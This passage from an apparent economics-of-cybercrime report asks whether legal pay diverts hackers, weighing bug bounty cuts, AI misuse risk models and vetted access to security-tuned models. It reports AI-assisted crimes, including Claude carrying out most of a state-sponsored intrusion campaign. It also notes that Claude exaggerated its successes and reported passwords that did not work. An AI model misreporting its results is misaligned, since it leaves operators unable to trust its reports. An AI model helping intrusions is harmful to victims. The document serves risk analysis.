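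The researchers compared each attacker's characteristics with the unemployment rate in the attacker's home district three months earlier. When unemployment was one percentage point higher, the attacker was 1.4 points more likely to have some higher education, 0.8 points more likely to have a record of terrorist activity and 0.6 points more likely to be over 20. A typical rise in unemployment of about five points would increase the share with higher education from 20% to about 26%. Attackers were also more likely to target large cities when unemployment was higher, though the number killed or injured did not consistently rise.

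Benmelech and colleagues found no consistent relation between unemployment and the number of attacks. Their final estimate is quite imprecise, although they call the result unambiguous. Its margin of error runs from a fall in attacks of about a third to a rise of about a quarter when unemployment goes up by five percentage points. The results on attackers' backgrounds also changed when the researchers added data on Israeli curfews, which halved the sample. The estimate for education fell from 1.4 to 0.6, and the estimate for age changed direction. The study supports the theory, but it covers one conflict and one kind of attack.

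If the theory is right, better jobs would not reduce the number of attacks, because the group would replace every graduate who found work. But the replacements would be less capable, so the attacks might do less damage. Jobs for the most skilled people would then matter more than jobs for everyone. It would also matter who ran the jobs scheme. Higher unemployment increased Hamas's share of the attackers, and the researchers think this is because Hamas controls access to schools, welfare and medical care, which people need more in a slump. They warn that aid passing through such a group could strengthen its hold over the population.

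The same reasoning applies to a government that wants to hire a few foreign weapons experts. If it needs five scientists and 1,000 are willing to go, grants that reduce the 1,000 to 500 may not stop it from filling the posts, although it may have to accept less capable people. Grants help more when the government can't tell who is willing and has to ask. In Ball's survey, 25% of scientists without Western grants were willing, compared with 12% of grant holders. A recruiter who approaches ten scientists at random has a 94% chance of finding at least one willing person at the 25% rate and a 72% chance at the 12% rate. With only three approaches, the chances are 58% and 32%. The recruiter can keep asking, but each person who refuses might report the offer to the security services.

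## How AI changes what legal and illegal hacking pays

Most of the hacker pay figures given so far date from before February 2026. That month, according to *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026), the bounty platform HackerOne went from receiving human-written reports to a flood of reports made with AI. By the third quarter it was getting 130% more reports than a year earlier. Criminals have the same kind of tools. Diversion depends on the gap between what a person can earn legally and illegally, so lowering both by the same amount would not change the choice. AI seems to be changing legal and illegal pay differently, and by different amounts for beginners and experts.

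### Why cheap bug reports cost so much to receive

With a good model, a hacker can search a program and write up a suspected flaw in minutes. The company that receives the report still has to reproduce the flaw, often on a specially prepared copy of the software, check whether anyone has already reported it, judge how much harm it could do and repair it. The software company Elastic used to get 600 to 850 reports a year through its bounty programme and saw a steep rise in AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026. Its analysts spend most of their time on reports they close without action.

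Suppose a company pays $1,000 for each real flaw and spends $100 checking each report. If one report in five is real, the company pays for five checks and one reward, so each real flaw costs it $1,500. If AI lowers the share to one in ten, the cost rises to $2,000. To get back to $1,500, the company would have to halve the reward. An honest researcher's pay can fall because other people send in invalid reports.

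Companies are receiving more reports of real flaws, which they have to fix, as well as more bad ones. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ уничтожил Bug Bounty. Даже Intel перестала платить за найденные уязвимости*, cites HackerOne figures in which reports rose by 76% over the year to March 2026 while the useful share stayed about the same. According to HackerOne (2026), security teams resolve critical flaws 61% faster than two years ago, yet the backlog of unresolved valid findings has grown by 131%. Antipov quotes another HackerOne figure for the backlog, a rise of more than 21 times. The two figures presumably cover different periods or customers, so they are reliable only as evidence that the backlog grew.

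A company with a long queue of flaws to repair gains little by paying for another that it won't fix for months. It may not need outsiders at all if it can run the same AI models itself. Keverenge (2026) notes in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that one of Google's own AI agents has found more than 500 flaws of a single common type in the company's web applications. In Zhou and Hui's model, outsiders are worth most to companies that are bad at finding their own flaws. AI is making many companies better at finding them.

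### The cuts of 2026

Several well-known programmes cut or stopped payments within a few months.

| Programme | Earlier reward | New reward | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Bug Bounty, critical flaw | $9,250 | $2,257 | May 2026 |
| Internet Bug Bounty, medium flaw | $1,843 | $297 | May 2026 |
| GitHub public programme, critical flaw | $20,000 to $30,000 or more | $10,000 | July 27, 2026 |
| Intel | $500 to $100,000 | None | Mid-September 2026 |
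| Google open-source programme, flaws in its main products | $500 to $7,500 | Reports paused | October 1, 2026 |

HackerOne runs the Internet Bug Bounty, which pays people who report flaws in open-source software that much of the internet depends on. It paused the programme in the spring, and its statements did not make clear whether the problem was worthless reports or too many good ones, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026). Node.js, which relied on the programme for its reward money, still accepts reports but no longer pays for them, according to InfoWorld. When payments resumed in May, at least one person who had reported a medium flaw months earlier got the new, lower rate, according to Lyons's *HackerOne takes an axe to its bug bounty rewards* (2026). Applying the lower rate to earlier reports may do more damage than the cut itself. The Liberian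 experiment suggested that people stay out of crime for money they expect to receive, and a hacker who has seen a reward drop by 84% after doing the work has less reason to expect the next one.

GitHub (2026), which hosts other people's software projects, split its bug bounty programme into a public one and an invitation-only one. The public programme now pays $2,000 for a medium flaw and $10,000 for a critical one, while the invitation-only programme pays $7,500 and at least $30,000. To qualify for the higher rates, a researcher must first find one critical flaw, two high ones, four medium ones or seven low ones. Newcomers may send up to four reports before they have a track record. The public rates fell by at least half at every level, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). GitHub kept the old rates for reports already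 filed.

Google has paused its open-source bug bounty, blaming a rise in automated reports, "the vast majority of which are not valid", and has promised an update in early 2027 (Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). The pause affects only a small part of Google's bounty payments. The programme received 192 reports in 2025 and paid just under $330,000 for 62 of them, according to heise's *Google*. That was about 2% of the $17.1 million Google paid in bounties that year. Google still accepts reports of ways to tamper with its software before it reaches users, which carried the programme's top payment of $31,337 in Google's 2025 reward table.

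Intel's change is the most drastic and the hardest to interpret. In April, its terms still promised money for valid reports. Its new programme offers public credit and legal protection but no cash, and the company has given no reason. Westphal (2026), in *Intel hat Belohnungsprogramm für Fund von Sicherheitslücken offenbar eingefroren*, mentions a flood of AI reports as a possible cause but calls this speculation, and could not establish whether the rewards have ended permanently. The unpaid programme had received 25 reports by September 29, according to Antipov, so some people will report flaws in Intel's products without pay. We can't tell how many people stopped reporting, because we have no count from the paid programme.

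Smaller projects had stopped paying for bug reports earlier. Curl, a tool that many other programs use to transfer data, ended its payments in January, and the software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April because of poor reports, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

### Who still earns more

Legal hacking still pays at least as much overall as it did before. HackerOne's researchers earned more than $47 million in the first half of 2026, over 25% more than a year earlier, according to its chief executive (Sprague (2026), in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*). HackerOne's *Securing AI in the age of autonomy* (2025) gave a total of $81 million for its whole report year. Google expects its 2026 payments to exceed its 2025 record, SecurityWeek reports, even though it has cut rewards for flaws in its Chrome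 browser. It has raised rewards for Android flaws, to as much as $1.5 million for the hardest attack (Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*).

Payments have grown much more slowly than reports. If the number of reports doubled while total payments rose by a quarter, the average payment per report fell by about 37%. Hourly income can still rise, because someone whose AI agent finds four real flaws in the time it used to take to find one earns twice as much even at half the price for each. But most programmes pay only the first person to report a flaw, and thousands of others are running similar agents on the same software, which is why HackerOne sees more duplicates where the code is public. The extra income should therefore go mainly to people who can find what the common tools miss. Sprague says that easy findings now pay less and that the researchers pulling ahead do work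 the models can't. She heads a company that sells access to human researchers, so she has an interest in saying this, but the reward tables at GitHub and Google are consistent with it.

This pattern is unhelpful for diversion. The experts who now earn more from bounties mostly had good legal options already. The people a legal earning channel is meant to reach, such as a self-taught 19-year-old in a town without security employers, tend to start with the easy flaws. HackerOne also reviews reports from researchers with a good record first, so beginners wait longer for an answer and for their money. Since the summer it has required anyone who reports to a paid programme to prove their identity. Unpaid programmes remain open to all, so a hacker without acceptable identity documents can still do the work but can't earn anything from it.

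Lower rewards might deter few beginners, since new hackers on HackerOne seem to respond little to the size of the reward. But the few who do care about the money may also be the most likely to sell a flaw elsewhere.

### A natural experiment with bounty cuts

These cuts could provide the test that bounty research lacks. Like the mass layoffs in the Brazilian study, a bounty cut takes income away from people regardless of what they have done. A researcher who earned most of their income from Intel lost it on a particular date. One could compare these researchers with others of similar skill and earnings whose main programme kept paying, and see who moved to another company, took a job, gave up, approached an exploit broker or started selling on criminal forums.

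The researchers in Intel's programme would probably be the best to study, since their rewards fell to zero and people who specialise in processors and firmware have few other programmes to turn to. GitHub's change is a weaker test because the company announced it in advance and honoured the old rates until July 27, which gave people a reason to hurry their reports. Google's pause affected too few people to be a useful test. Even if the 62 reports rewarded in 2025 all came from different people, and one in 50 of those people turned to crime, there would be only about one extra offender.

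A before-and-after comparison without the comparison group would also mislead, because the same AI tools that led companies to cut rewards were changing how much people could earn from a flaw on the black market.

The companies' announcements give figures for reports and payments but don't show what the researchers who lost income did next. HackerOne could track some of them, because it knows who stopped reporting to which programme, and its new identity checks make it harder for one person to appear as several. But its records would show only moves between its own customers. To see moves to criminal forums, somebody would have to match HackerOne usernames with those on the forums, or ask the researchers, though those who had turned to crime would probably lie.

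### Entry-level jobs

Salaried work is a larger market than bounties, and a young programmer loses more by failing to get a first job than by failing to sell a bug. The 2026 evidence on whether AI is making those first jobs harder to get is mixed.

*No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. According to the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026), permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but total employment has not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring had also dropped in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, 2026, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*).

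The Canadian result is a reason to read the American and French studies with caution. If a weak economy led firms to stop hiring young people in all occupations, someone who looked only at programming jobs could wrongly attribute the fall to AI. Still, the American and French studies both find a larger gap in exposed jobs, which a general slump alone would not explain. But exposed jobs include many besides programming, and the security jobs a young hacker would want are a small part of them.

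If the Stanford gap does reflect lost openings for programmers, it affects the age group in which the Brazilian and American studies found that losing income increased crime the most. Those studies looked at people who lost a wage or a benefit, whereas a graduate who never gets a first job loses the training and higher salary that would have followed. The prospect of that training and salary deters only people who believe in it, so if young programmers come to think that AI will soon do the work, some of the deterrent disappears even while entry-level jobs still exist.

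### What AI does to criminal pay

*Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) reports on an analysis of criminal forums, markets and messaging channels by the security company Sophos. Some users feared that sellers of AI tools would take work from people who write malware by hand. One complained that the products would get worse as developers left their coding to AI. Others thought the talk about new models was exaggerated. Sophos acknowledges that the loudest people on each side dominate these discussions, and that some criminals may be trying the tools without posting about them. The study shows that some malware writers expect to earn less, but it doesn't measure what anyone earns.

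If they are right, this should help diversion. If competition from AI lowered the criminal income in the earlier example from $40,000 to $25,000, crime would be worth only $7,000 a year to the programmer after the expected penalty and the distaste, and even a badly paid legal job would be better. People who answer victims' calls or customers' complaints for a criminal service may lose more income, because their work needs less skill. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports that one tool sold in these markets runs a fraudulent call centre in 25 languages and adds background noise to make it sound real.

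But the money saved on wages goes to whoever runs the scheme, and AI also makes a scheme easier to run. The programmer who loses a $25,000 contract might start a one-person ransomware business instead. Wages for hired criminals can therefore fall while profits for independent ones rise, and a survey of job advertisements like Kaspersky's would measure only the wages. Repeating that survey now would still be worthwhile, since it would show whether offers to malware writers have fallen since 2022.

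AI-powered tools are cheap. Muncaster reports that the security company Halcyon searched 77 Telegram channels, 20 dark-web forums and five markets, and found 38 posts mentioning such tools in December and 1,486 in February. Stolen ChatGPT accounts started at ten cents, and many sellers offered a free version. The increase in posts is large enough that some of it is probably real, but one seller with an automated account can post the same advertisement hundreds of times, and the posts don't show how many sales were made. Low prices could also mean that the goods are poor.

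Companies have cut rewards because they can't check and repair flaws as fast as people find them. Attackers don't have that problem, and this difference seems more important than any of these figures. An attack shows whether the flaw is real, duplicates don't matter much, and attackers don't have to repair anything. A longer queue for defenders also keeps each flaw useful for longer. According to Keverenge, GrapheneOS, a project that makes a security-focused version of Android, says the volume of AI-found flaws has "completely overwhelmed" Google and is affecting how Google delivers fixes. Cheap discovery therefore lowers the legal price of a routine flaw while making some illegal uses of it more profitable.

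Criminals face bottlenecks too, because they still have to persuade victims to pay, launder the money and avoid being cheated by partners. These limits will keep many capable programmers from making much from crime. The black-market price of a software flaw could rise or fall, since honest searching for flaws may raise it and criminals' own AI tools may lower it.

### Who has been caught using AI

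*'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (IBTimes UK, October 2026) reported that a Chinese-speaking hacker had used AI agents to break into more than 100 company websites, at a cost of about $50 per attack in model fees. A "script kiddie" runs attacks written by others without understanding them. One hundred attacks would cost about $5,000, which a single victim's payment could cover many times over. Before AI, investigators could judge hackers' skill from the sophistication of their attacks, but that inference is much weaker now that agents can do much of the work, as they did here.

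AI developers can sometimes see more because they have records of what users typed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described several cases in August 2025. One person used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including emergency services, and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Another sold ransomware to other criminals for $400 to $1,200, and appeared unable to write or repair its central parts without Claude. Anthropic also found that North Koreans who could barely program were using Claude to hold remote jobs at large American companies. Claude gave them a legal way to earn, and their wages helped to fund a weapons programme.

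Unlike the ransomware seller and the North Koreans, who had little skill, the attackers in Anthropic's next major case, from November 2025, were highly skilled. Anthropic identified them as a Chinese state-sponsored group that attacked about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at only four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude also exaggerated its successes and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. A beginner would have been less able to spot the errors. These cases are more than a year old, and newer models make fewer such mistakes and can work alone for much longer.

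Skilled offenders are probably underrepresented in these cases, as they are in arrest records, so the mix of novices and experts here is not a reliable guide to the mix among all offenders. Anthropic can observe only its own users, and it catches those whose activity looks suspicious. Someone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own machine leaves no record with any developer, and skilled offenders are better able to do this and have more reason to.

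### More offenders and more capable ones

The cases show that AI lets people commit crimes that used to be beyond them, and lets people who were already capable commit more. Both can happen because a computer crime consists of many tasks. A novice may have been unable to write the malware, so a model that writes it removes the only obstacle. An expert could write it but had to spend days on each target, so a model that does the routine work lets the expert attack 30 targets instead of three. At Infosecurity Europe, Halcyon's Cynthia Kaiser told companies to prepare for both a surge of low-skilled attackers and continuing pressure from sophisticated groups.

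The value of a legal job offer depends heavily on whether AI mainly replaces hacking skill or multiplies it. When AI replaces skill, a trained hacker earns little more from crime than an untrained one, so training pushes people less towards crime. But a criminal group that loses its programmer to a security firm can replace them with almost anyone who has an AI subscription. When AI multiplies skill, the programmer is much harder to replace, so hiring that person away prevents far more harm, but the legal employer also has to compete with a far higher criminal income.

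A wider pool of potential hackers also changes whom legal work has to attract. Someone who can break into a company only with a model's help may not have skills that a security firm or bounty programme would pay for, particularly now that companies can run the same model themselves. Better pay in an ordinary job might sway such a person, but the prospect of a security career probably would not. Computer crime used to require skills that employers also wanted, and diversion into legal work depended on that overlap.

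## What diversion is worth in a model of AI misuse

If people without security skills can now break into companies, hiring the skilled ones away removes a smaller share of the harm than it used to. Working out how much smaller takes a threat model, meaning an explicit account of who might cause harm, by what route, how often and with what result. The simplest kind multiplies four quantities for each type of offender and adds up the results:

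H = Σ Nᵢ · aᵢ · sᵢ · dᵢ

- H is the expected harm in a year.
- Nᵢ is the number of offenders of type i.
- aᵢ is the number of attempts each of them makes in a year.
- sᵢ is the chance that an attempt succeeds.
- dᵢ is the average damage from a success.

Legal earnings mainly affect N and a. Someone who quits crime for a job lowers N, while someone who takes a job but keeps hacking at weekends lowers only a.

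In the model, each of the four conditions for diversion becomes a multiplier. Let m be the share of a group for whom money matters, c the share of those people whom the channel reaches, k the share of their criminal attempts that they give up, and r the share of that lost crime that newcomers take over. The channel then prevents m · c · k · (1 − r) of the group's harm. If all four shares are one half, it prevents one sixteenth of the harm, or about 6%.

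### How a published model counts offenders

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of this kind, ranging from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. Their companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), argues that tests of what an AI model can do often miss how attackers behave.

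The researchers' fullest example covers ransomware groups of about ten people who attack small and medium-sized businesses, in a world where AI gives no significant help. They roughly estimate the number of groups in several steps. Eight large ransomware services might have 700 affiliates between them, and if about a third of those are ten-person groups, there are roughly 200 such groups. The researchers assume that 40% of these attack businesses of the right size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the remainder get in through a software flaw. That leaves about ten groups, with a plausible range of one to 40.

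No step in this chain depends on wages, unemployment or anything else in the legal job market. When Murray and colleagues add AI, the number of groups can change only with the AI's score on a cybersecurity test. They treat pay only as an expense. They suggest $100,000 a month could cover a ten-person team, especially if a Russian expert earns about $30,000 a year, and conclude that costs don't limit the number of attacks.

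The most likely values are 200 attempts a year per group, a 6.4% chance of technical success and about $815,000 in ransom and recovery costs per success. Together they imply losses of roughly $104 million a year for the ten groups, which is about $10 million per group or $1 million per member. A scheme that spent $30,000 per person would break even if it diverted about one in every 35 people, provided that a group which lost one member in ten did a tenth less harm. The harm might not fall if the group hired a replacement. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

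Based on the same figures, such a group would probably be hard to outbid. About 30% of victims pay, and the average payment is $550,000. After the ransomware service takes a fifth, equal shares would come to about $170,000 a member before expenses, more than five times the Russian salary. Shares are probably far from equal, though, and hired staff on wages like those Conti paid would be much easier to attract to legal work.

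A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the team's LessWrong post about its models, objected that the number of attacks could soar if attacking became very profitable, and that defenders would spend more if their losses grew. The team agreed. Its models treat all the inputs as independent, and linking them would require more estimates from experts, which might be poor.

A simple way to include legal pay in such a model is to let the number of offenders, N, depend on it through an elasticity. If the elasticity were −0.5, a 10% rise in legal pay would cut N by 5%. There is no known estimate of this elasticity for computer criminals.

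### A hundred experts and 900 amateurs

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 skilled and 900 unskilled offenders each make ten attempts a year. Without AI, the skilled succeed 10% of the time and the unskilled 0.1%. AI raises those rates to 20% and 2%. A legal way to earn diverts a fifth of the skilled group.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents caused by the 100 skilled offenders | 100 | 200 |
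| Incidents caused by the 900 unskilled offenders | 9 | 180 |
| Total | 109 | 380 |
| Prevented by diverting 20 skilled offenders | 20 (18%) | 40 (11%) |
| Remaining | 89 | 340 |

With AI, the same 20 job offers prevent twice as many incidents, though a smaller share of the total. The number prevented should guide a decision about whether to fund the channel. The incidents that remain matter for judging whether the channel makes it safe to release a powerful model, and the bottom row shows that there are still more than three times as many as the original total.

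The share falls only because AI helps the unskilled more than the skilled. If AI had doubled both success rates, diversion would still prevent 18%. If it had raised the unskilled rate to 5%, diversion would prevent 6%. The cases that AI developers have caught include both novices and experts, so they don't show which assumption is closer to the truth. Across their nine models, Murray and colleagues found no consistent tendency for AI to help weak attackers more than strong ones. However, human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine, and language models playing the part of experts did so for the rest.

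The example also assumes that the 20 diverted people are typical. Participants in a workshop held by Murray and colleagues discussed the sale of access to hacked companies, where the top eight sellers account for 80% of the listings. Suppose skilled offenders are as unequal, so that 20 of them cause 160 of the 200 incidents and the other 80 cause 40. If all 20 who leave come from the less successful 80, who give up the least by leaving, the channel prevents ten incidents (under 3% of the total) rather than 40.

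Better defences that cut every attacker's success rate by a tenth would prevent 38 incidents when attackers have AI, almost as many as diverting a fifth of the experts. Without AI, they would prevent only 11, compared with 20 for diversion. The case for measures that work against all attackers therefore grows stronger as AI gives more people the ability to attack.

### Replacement

If equally skilled newcomers take half of the 20 vacated places, the channel prevents 20 incidents a year instead of 40. Unskilled newcomers reduce the benefit less. With AI, each causes 0.2 incidents a year, compared with two for an expert, so the channel would still prevent 36 a year even if they filled all 20 places. Without AI, they would reduce the benefit by almost nothing.

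The evidence on how quickly newcomers arrive is mostly about arrests. Murray and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of ransomware groups listing victims rose from 43 to 68 after police disrupted LockBit, then the leading ransomware service, in February 2024. But the number of groups is a poor measure of how much crime newcomers took over. The same affiliates may have split into smaller groups, and total ransom payments fell by about 36% in a year, according to a report by the company Chainalysis that Murray and colleagues also cite.

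Some of the security experts thought the hardest part of becoming a ransomware affiliate was getting a service to accept you, and that AI couldn't help much with that. LockBit, for example, had asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Other experts expected newcomers to work alone with old ransomware code, particularly where the rule of law is weak, though threats are less credible when they come from an unknown name. If gaining trust is the main obstacle, a criminal group would struggle to replace a member who left for a legal job, even if many people had the technical skills.

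### When training creates offenders

A channel that teaches security skills may also turn a few people into capable offenders. Suppose the scheme that diverts 20 experts also trains 1,000 young people who would never otherwise have broken into anything. In the example with AI, each new expert offender causes two incidents a year, exactly what each diversion prevents. The scheme breaks even when

b = D · (1 − r) / T

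Here b is the share of trainees who become offenders, D is the number of people diverted, r is the share of those diverted whom newcomers replace, and T is the number of trainees. With no replacement, the break-even value of b is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. If newcomers replace half of those diverted, it drops to 1%.

A rate of 1% or 2% would be high for ordinary students, judging by how few Dutch adults the police suspected of hacking. But it is plausible for a diversion scheme, which deliberately recruits people at risk. Some of those recruits would have offended anyway as amateurs, in which case the training adds 1.8 incidents a year rather than two. The formula also leaves out the benefit from trainees who become defenders and lower every attacker's success rate. A large training scheme could do more good that way than by diverting people from misuse.

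### One worm against a thousand offenders

Counting incidents works as a measure of harm for profit-seeking crime, where many attacks do roughly comparable damage, but not for rare disasters. At $815,000 each, the 380 incidents in the example would cost about $310 million. A single person with a 3% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage adds about as much expected harm as all 1,000 offenders together. A channel that diverted everyone else but missed that person would remove only about half of the expected harm.

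Damage of that size has happened. In 2017 a worm called NotPetya, a program that spread from computer to computer by itself, made data unusable on the computers it infected. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the research centre GovAI, estimate that it cost about $10 billion, and they think a worst-case version could have cost around $100 billion.

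Halstead and Righetti asked what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to write the kind of attack code such a worm needs. They put the number of these hackers at 10,000 to 100,000, and estimated that expected damage from the first such worm would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The estimate draws on a survey of about 20 people, which ended in January 2026. Respondents forecast that AI would have this ability in 2029 or 2031. Models have since become much better at writing attack code, and Halstead and Righetti now regard those forecasts as conservative.

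For each class of attacker, their model multiplies the chance that its members are capable, the chance that at least one is willing and the damage. It then works out the chance that at least one class attacks. There is no separate term for the number of attackers, so nobody can subtract the diverted people from it, and Halstead and Righetti say that in retrospect they would have preferred to include one. A simple version shows why it matters. If an average of M people a year are both able and willing to release a worm, and they act independently, the chance of at least one attack is

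P = 1 − e^(−M)

| Average number of attackers a year (M) | Chance of at least one attack | After diverting a fifth of them | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 7.7% | 19% |
| 1 | 63% | 55% | 13% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 98.2% | 1% |

Diversion does the most to prevent a disaster while very few people are able to cause one. Once AI has made the attack easy, diverting a fifth of would-be attackers still reduces the number of attacks, but at least one will almost certainly happen.

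Job offers are also unlikely to reach the right people. Destroying data at random earns little, so the hackers who would do it are probably not motivated by pay. Profit-seeking criminals may even avoid it. The group behind Conficker, a worm that infected about ten million computers starting in 2008, never used them for a major attack because it feared prosecution.

Biological weapons are a more extreme case. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considered an AI system that raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and that also helped measurably with the rest of an attack. According to GovAI's summary of the report, such a system might raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist from 0.1% to 0.6%, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths a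 year. If legal work diverted a fifth of the potential attackers, it would prevent about 2,000 of those expected deaths a year, which would justify a very large budget.

But the value of diversion depends almost entirely on whether it reaches people who would otherwise do harm. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the average American mass shooter has no particular expertise or access to resources. A laboratory would not have hired him. Grants to biologists reach people who already have the knowledge, but the surveys of Russian weapons scientists measured willingness to work for a foreign state, not to start an epidemic.

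### States and ideologues

An average across all skilled offenders overstates what legal pay can do if some of them don't respond to such pay. Suppose that ten of the 100 experts work for a state or a cause, and that each does ten times as much damage as a profit-seeker. The 90 profit-seekers then account for 90 units of harm and the other ten for 100. Diverting a fifth of the profit-seekers prevents 18 of the 190 units, or about 9% of the experts' harm instead of 20%.

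Halstead and Righetti treat each state as one actor, with about five in the most capable class and ten to 50 in the class below. An operation by a top state can involve the equivalent of 1,000 specialists and a budget of up to $1 billion. If 20 of those specialists left for private companies, the state would still add one to N. It might attack a little less often or less well until it had trained successors, but its decision to attack depends on its government's aims and fear of retaliation. This holds even when the state wants money, as North Korea apparently did when it released WannaCry, another 2017 worm. It is therefore more useful to classify attacks by who decides on them than by whether they make a profit.

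Ideologues do decide for themselves, but m is close to zero for them. Their numbers rise and fall with wars, grievances and recruitment, so a model that tied those numbers to wages would wrongly predict a benefit from job schemes.

### Which inputs matter most

A 10% error in any multiplier changes the answer by 10%, so the inputs that matter most are those that could be furthest from the current guess. The numerical ranges in the table come from Murray and colleagues' ransomware example.

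| Input | How far it could change the value of one diversion | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Number of offenders | Little; it mainly limits the size of the scheme | Rough estimates, from one to 40 groups |
| Attempts per offender | About sevenfold (75 to 500 a year) | Successful attacks, but few failed ones |
| Chance of success | Several-fold | Mostly expert judgement |
| Damage per success | About fivefold for ransomware, far more for worms | Surveys of victims |
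| Response to legal pay | From nothing to full diversion | People on low incomes, but not hackers offered a real job |
| Crime given up after taking the job | From nothing to all of it | Hours of illicit work among Liberian ex-fighters |
| Replacement | From full benefit to none | Almost nothing |
| Trainees who become offenders | Could turn the benefit into a loss | Nothing |

Murray and colleagues found that none of their four inputs explained most of the uncertainty in total harm, although human experts disagreed much more about the numbers of attackers and attempts than about the chances of success. Research on AI misuse concentrates on success rates because anyone can test an AI model. These misuse models don't include the inputs specific to diversion, several of which could cancel its benefit.

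Replacement may be the easiest of them to study. Conti's leaked chats cover the work of its personnel department, so a researcher could look up when programmers left, how long their jobs stayed unfilled and whether attacks slowed in the meantime.

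## Who gets access to capable models, and who is paid for using them well

A hacker who wants to earn a legal living now needs good AI models as well as willing customers. By default, the leading models refuse some of the work security testers do, such as turning a suspected flaw into a working attack to prove the flaw is real. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google relax these refusals for users they have checked, which is known as vetted access. Their rules for vetted access therefore affect both who can earn money from security work and who can misuse a model.

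### What the companies ask for

OpenAI calls its programme Daybreak. Under the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, models refuse fewer requests for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking suspected flaws. The higher tier, Daybreak Red, covers penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and gives access to models built for security work. According to OpenAI, individuals can apply only for Blue, which leaves the normal refusals in place on the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Individual applicants must be at least 18, pay for a subscription, prove their identity and own a physical security key, a device used for signing in.

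Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Individuals, including bug bounty hunters, can apply for the lowest with a government photo ID, a paid plan and a description of their security work. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. This tier covers much the same work as Daybreak Blue, but it includes Anthropic's most capable models. Only organisations can get the second tier, which covers penetration testing and writing attacks. A small testing firm with no recognised accreditation needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent client work. The third tier is for teams that test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

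Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* accepts only organisations. They apply through their Google Cloud account team, and Google checks their security history and ethical record. The programme had more than 650 partners in September (Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). In October these partners were the first to get Google's Gemini 4 Argon model, without its usual guardrails (Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Everyone else has to use Google's generally available models. These include Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google opened to paying developers and businesses in November (Kovacs (2026), in *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code*).

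| Programme | What an individual must provide | What only organisations can get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak | Proof of identity and age, paid plan, physical security key | Fewer refusals on the newest models; specialised security models |
| Anthropic Cyber Verification Program | Photo ID, paid plan, description of security work | Penetration testing and writing attacks |
| Google Fairwind | Individuals cannot apply | Everything in the programme |

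A self-taught bounty hunter can meet the first two sets of requirements fairly easily, but the individual tiers don't cover writing exploits, which programmes such as Apple's have paid extra for. Anthropic counts independent bounty hunting as internal use, which every tier covers. Testing a client's systems needs separate approval and a company officer's signature, so the rules suit bounty hunters better than freelance testers.

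### Countries left out

As of June 2026, OpenAI's list of countries where it offers its programming interface did not include Russia, Belarus, China, Iran, Cuba, Syria, North Korea or Venezuela. It included Romania, Moldova, Nigeria, India and, with some exceptions, Ukraine. The list therefore excluded three of the seven highest-ranked countries in the World Cybercrime Index. OpenAI also says that Daybreak "isn't available in every region".

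Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) also bars any organisation more than half owned by companies from unsupported regions, wherever it operates. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* notes that Chinese firms had been using subsidiaries in Singapore to get around export controls. A security tester in Singapore can now lose access because of who owns their employer.

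Nationality can also affect who gets access. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. To make sure it complied, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. More than 50 security professionals asked the government to lift the order, arguing that other models could do similar work (Poireault (2026), in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*). By late August, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 to business customers in a code-scanning product. But the episode shows that a foreign researcher whose income depends on an American model can suddenly lose access to it.

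These limits exist mainly for national security reasons, and they probably make it harder for hostile states to use the models. They also exclude people like Conti's programmers, who might have accepted a legal alternative.

### Who fails the checks

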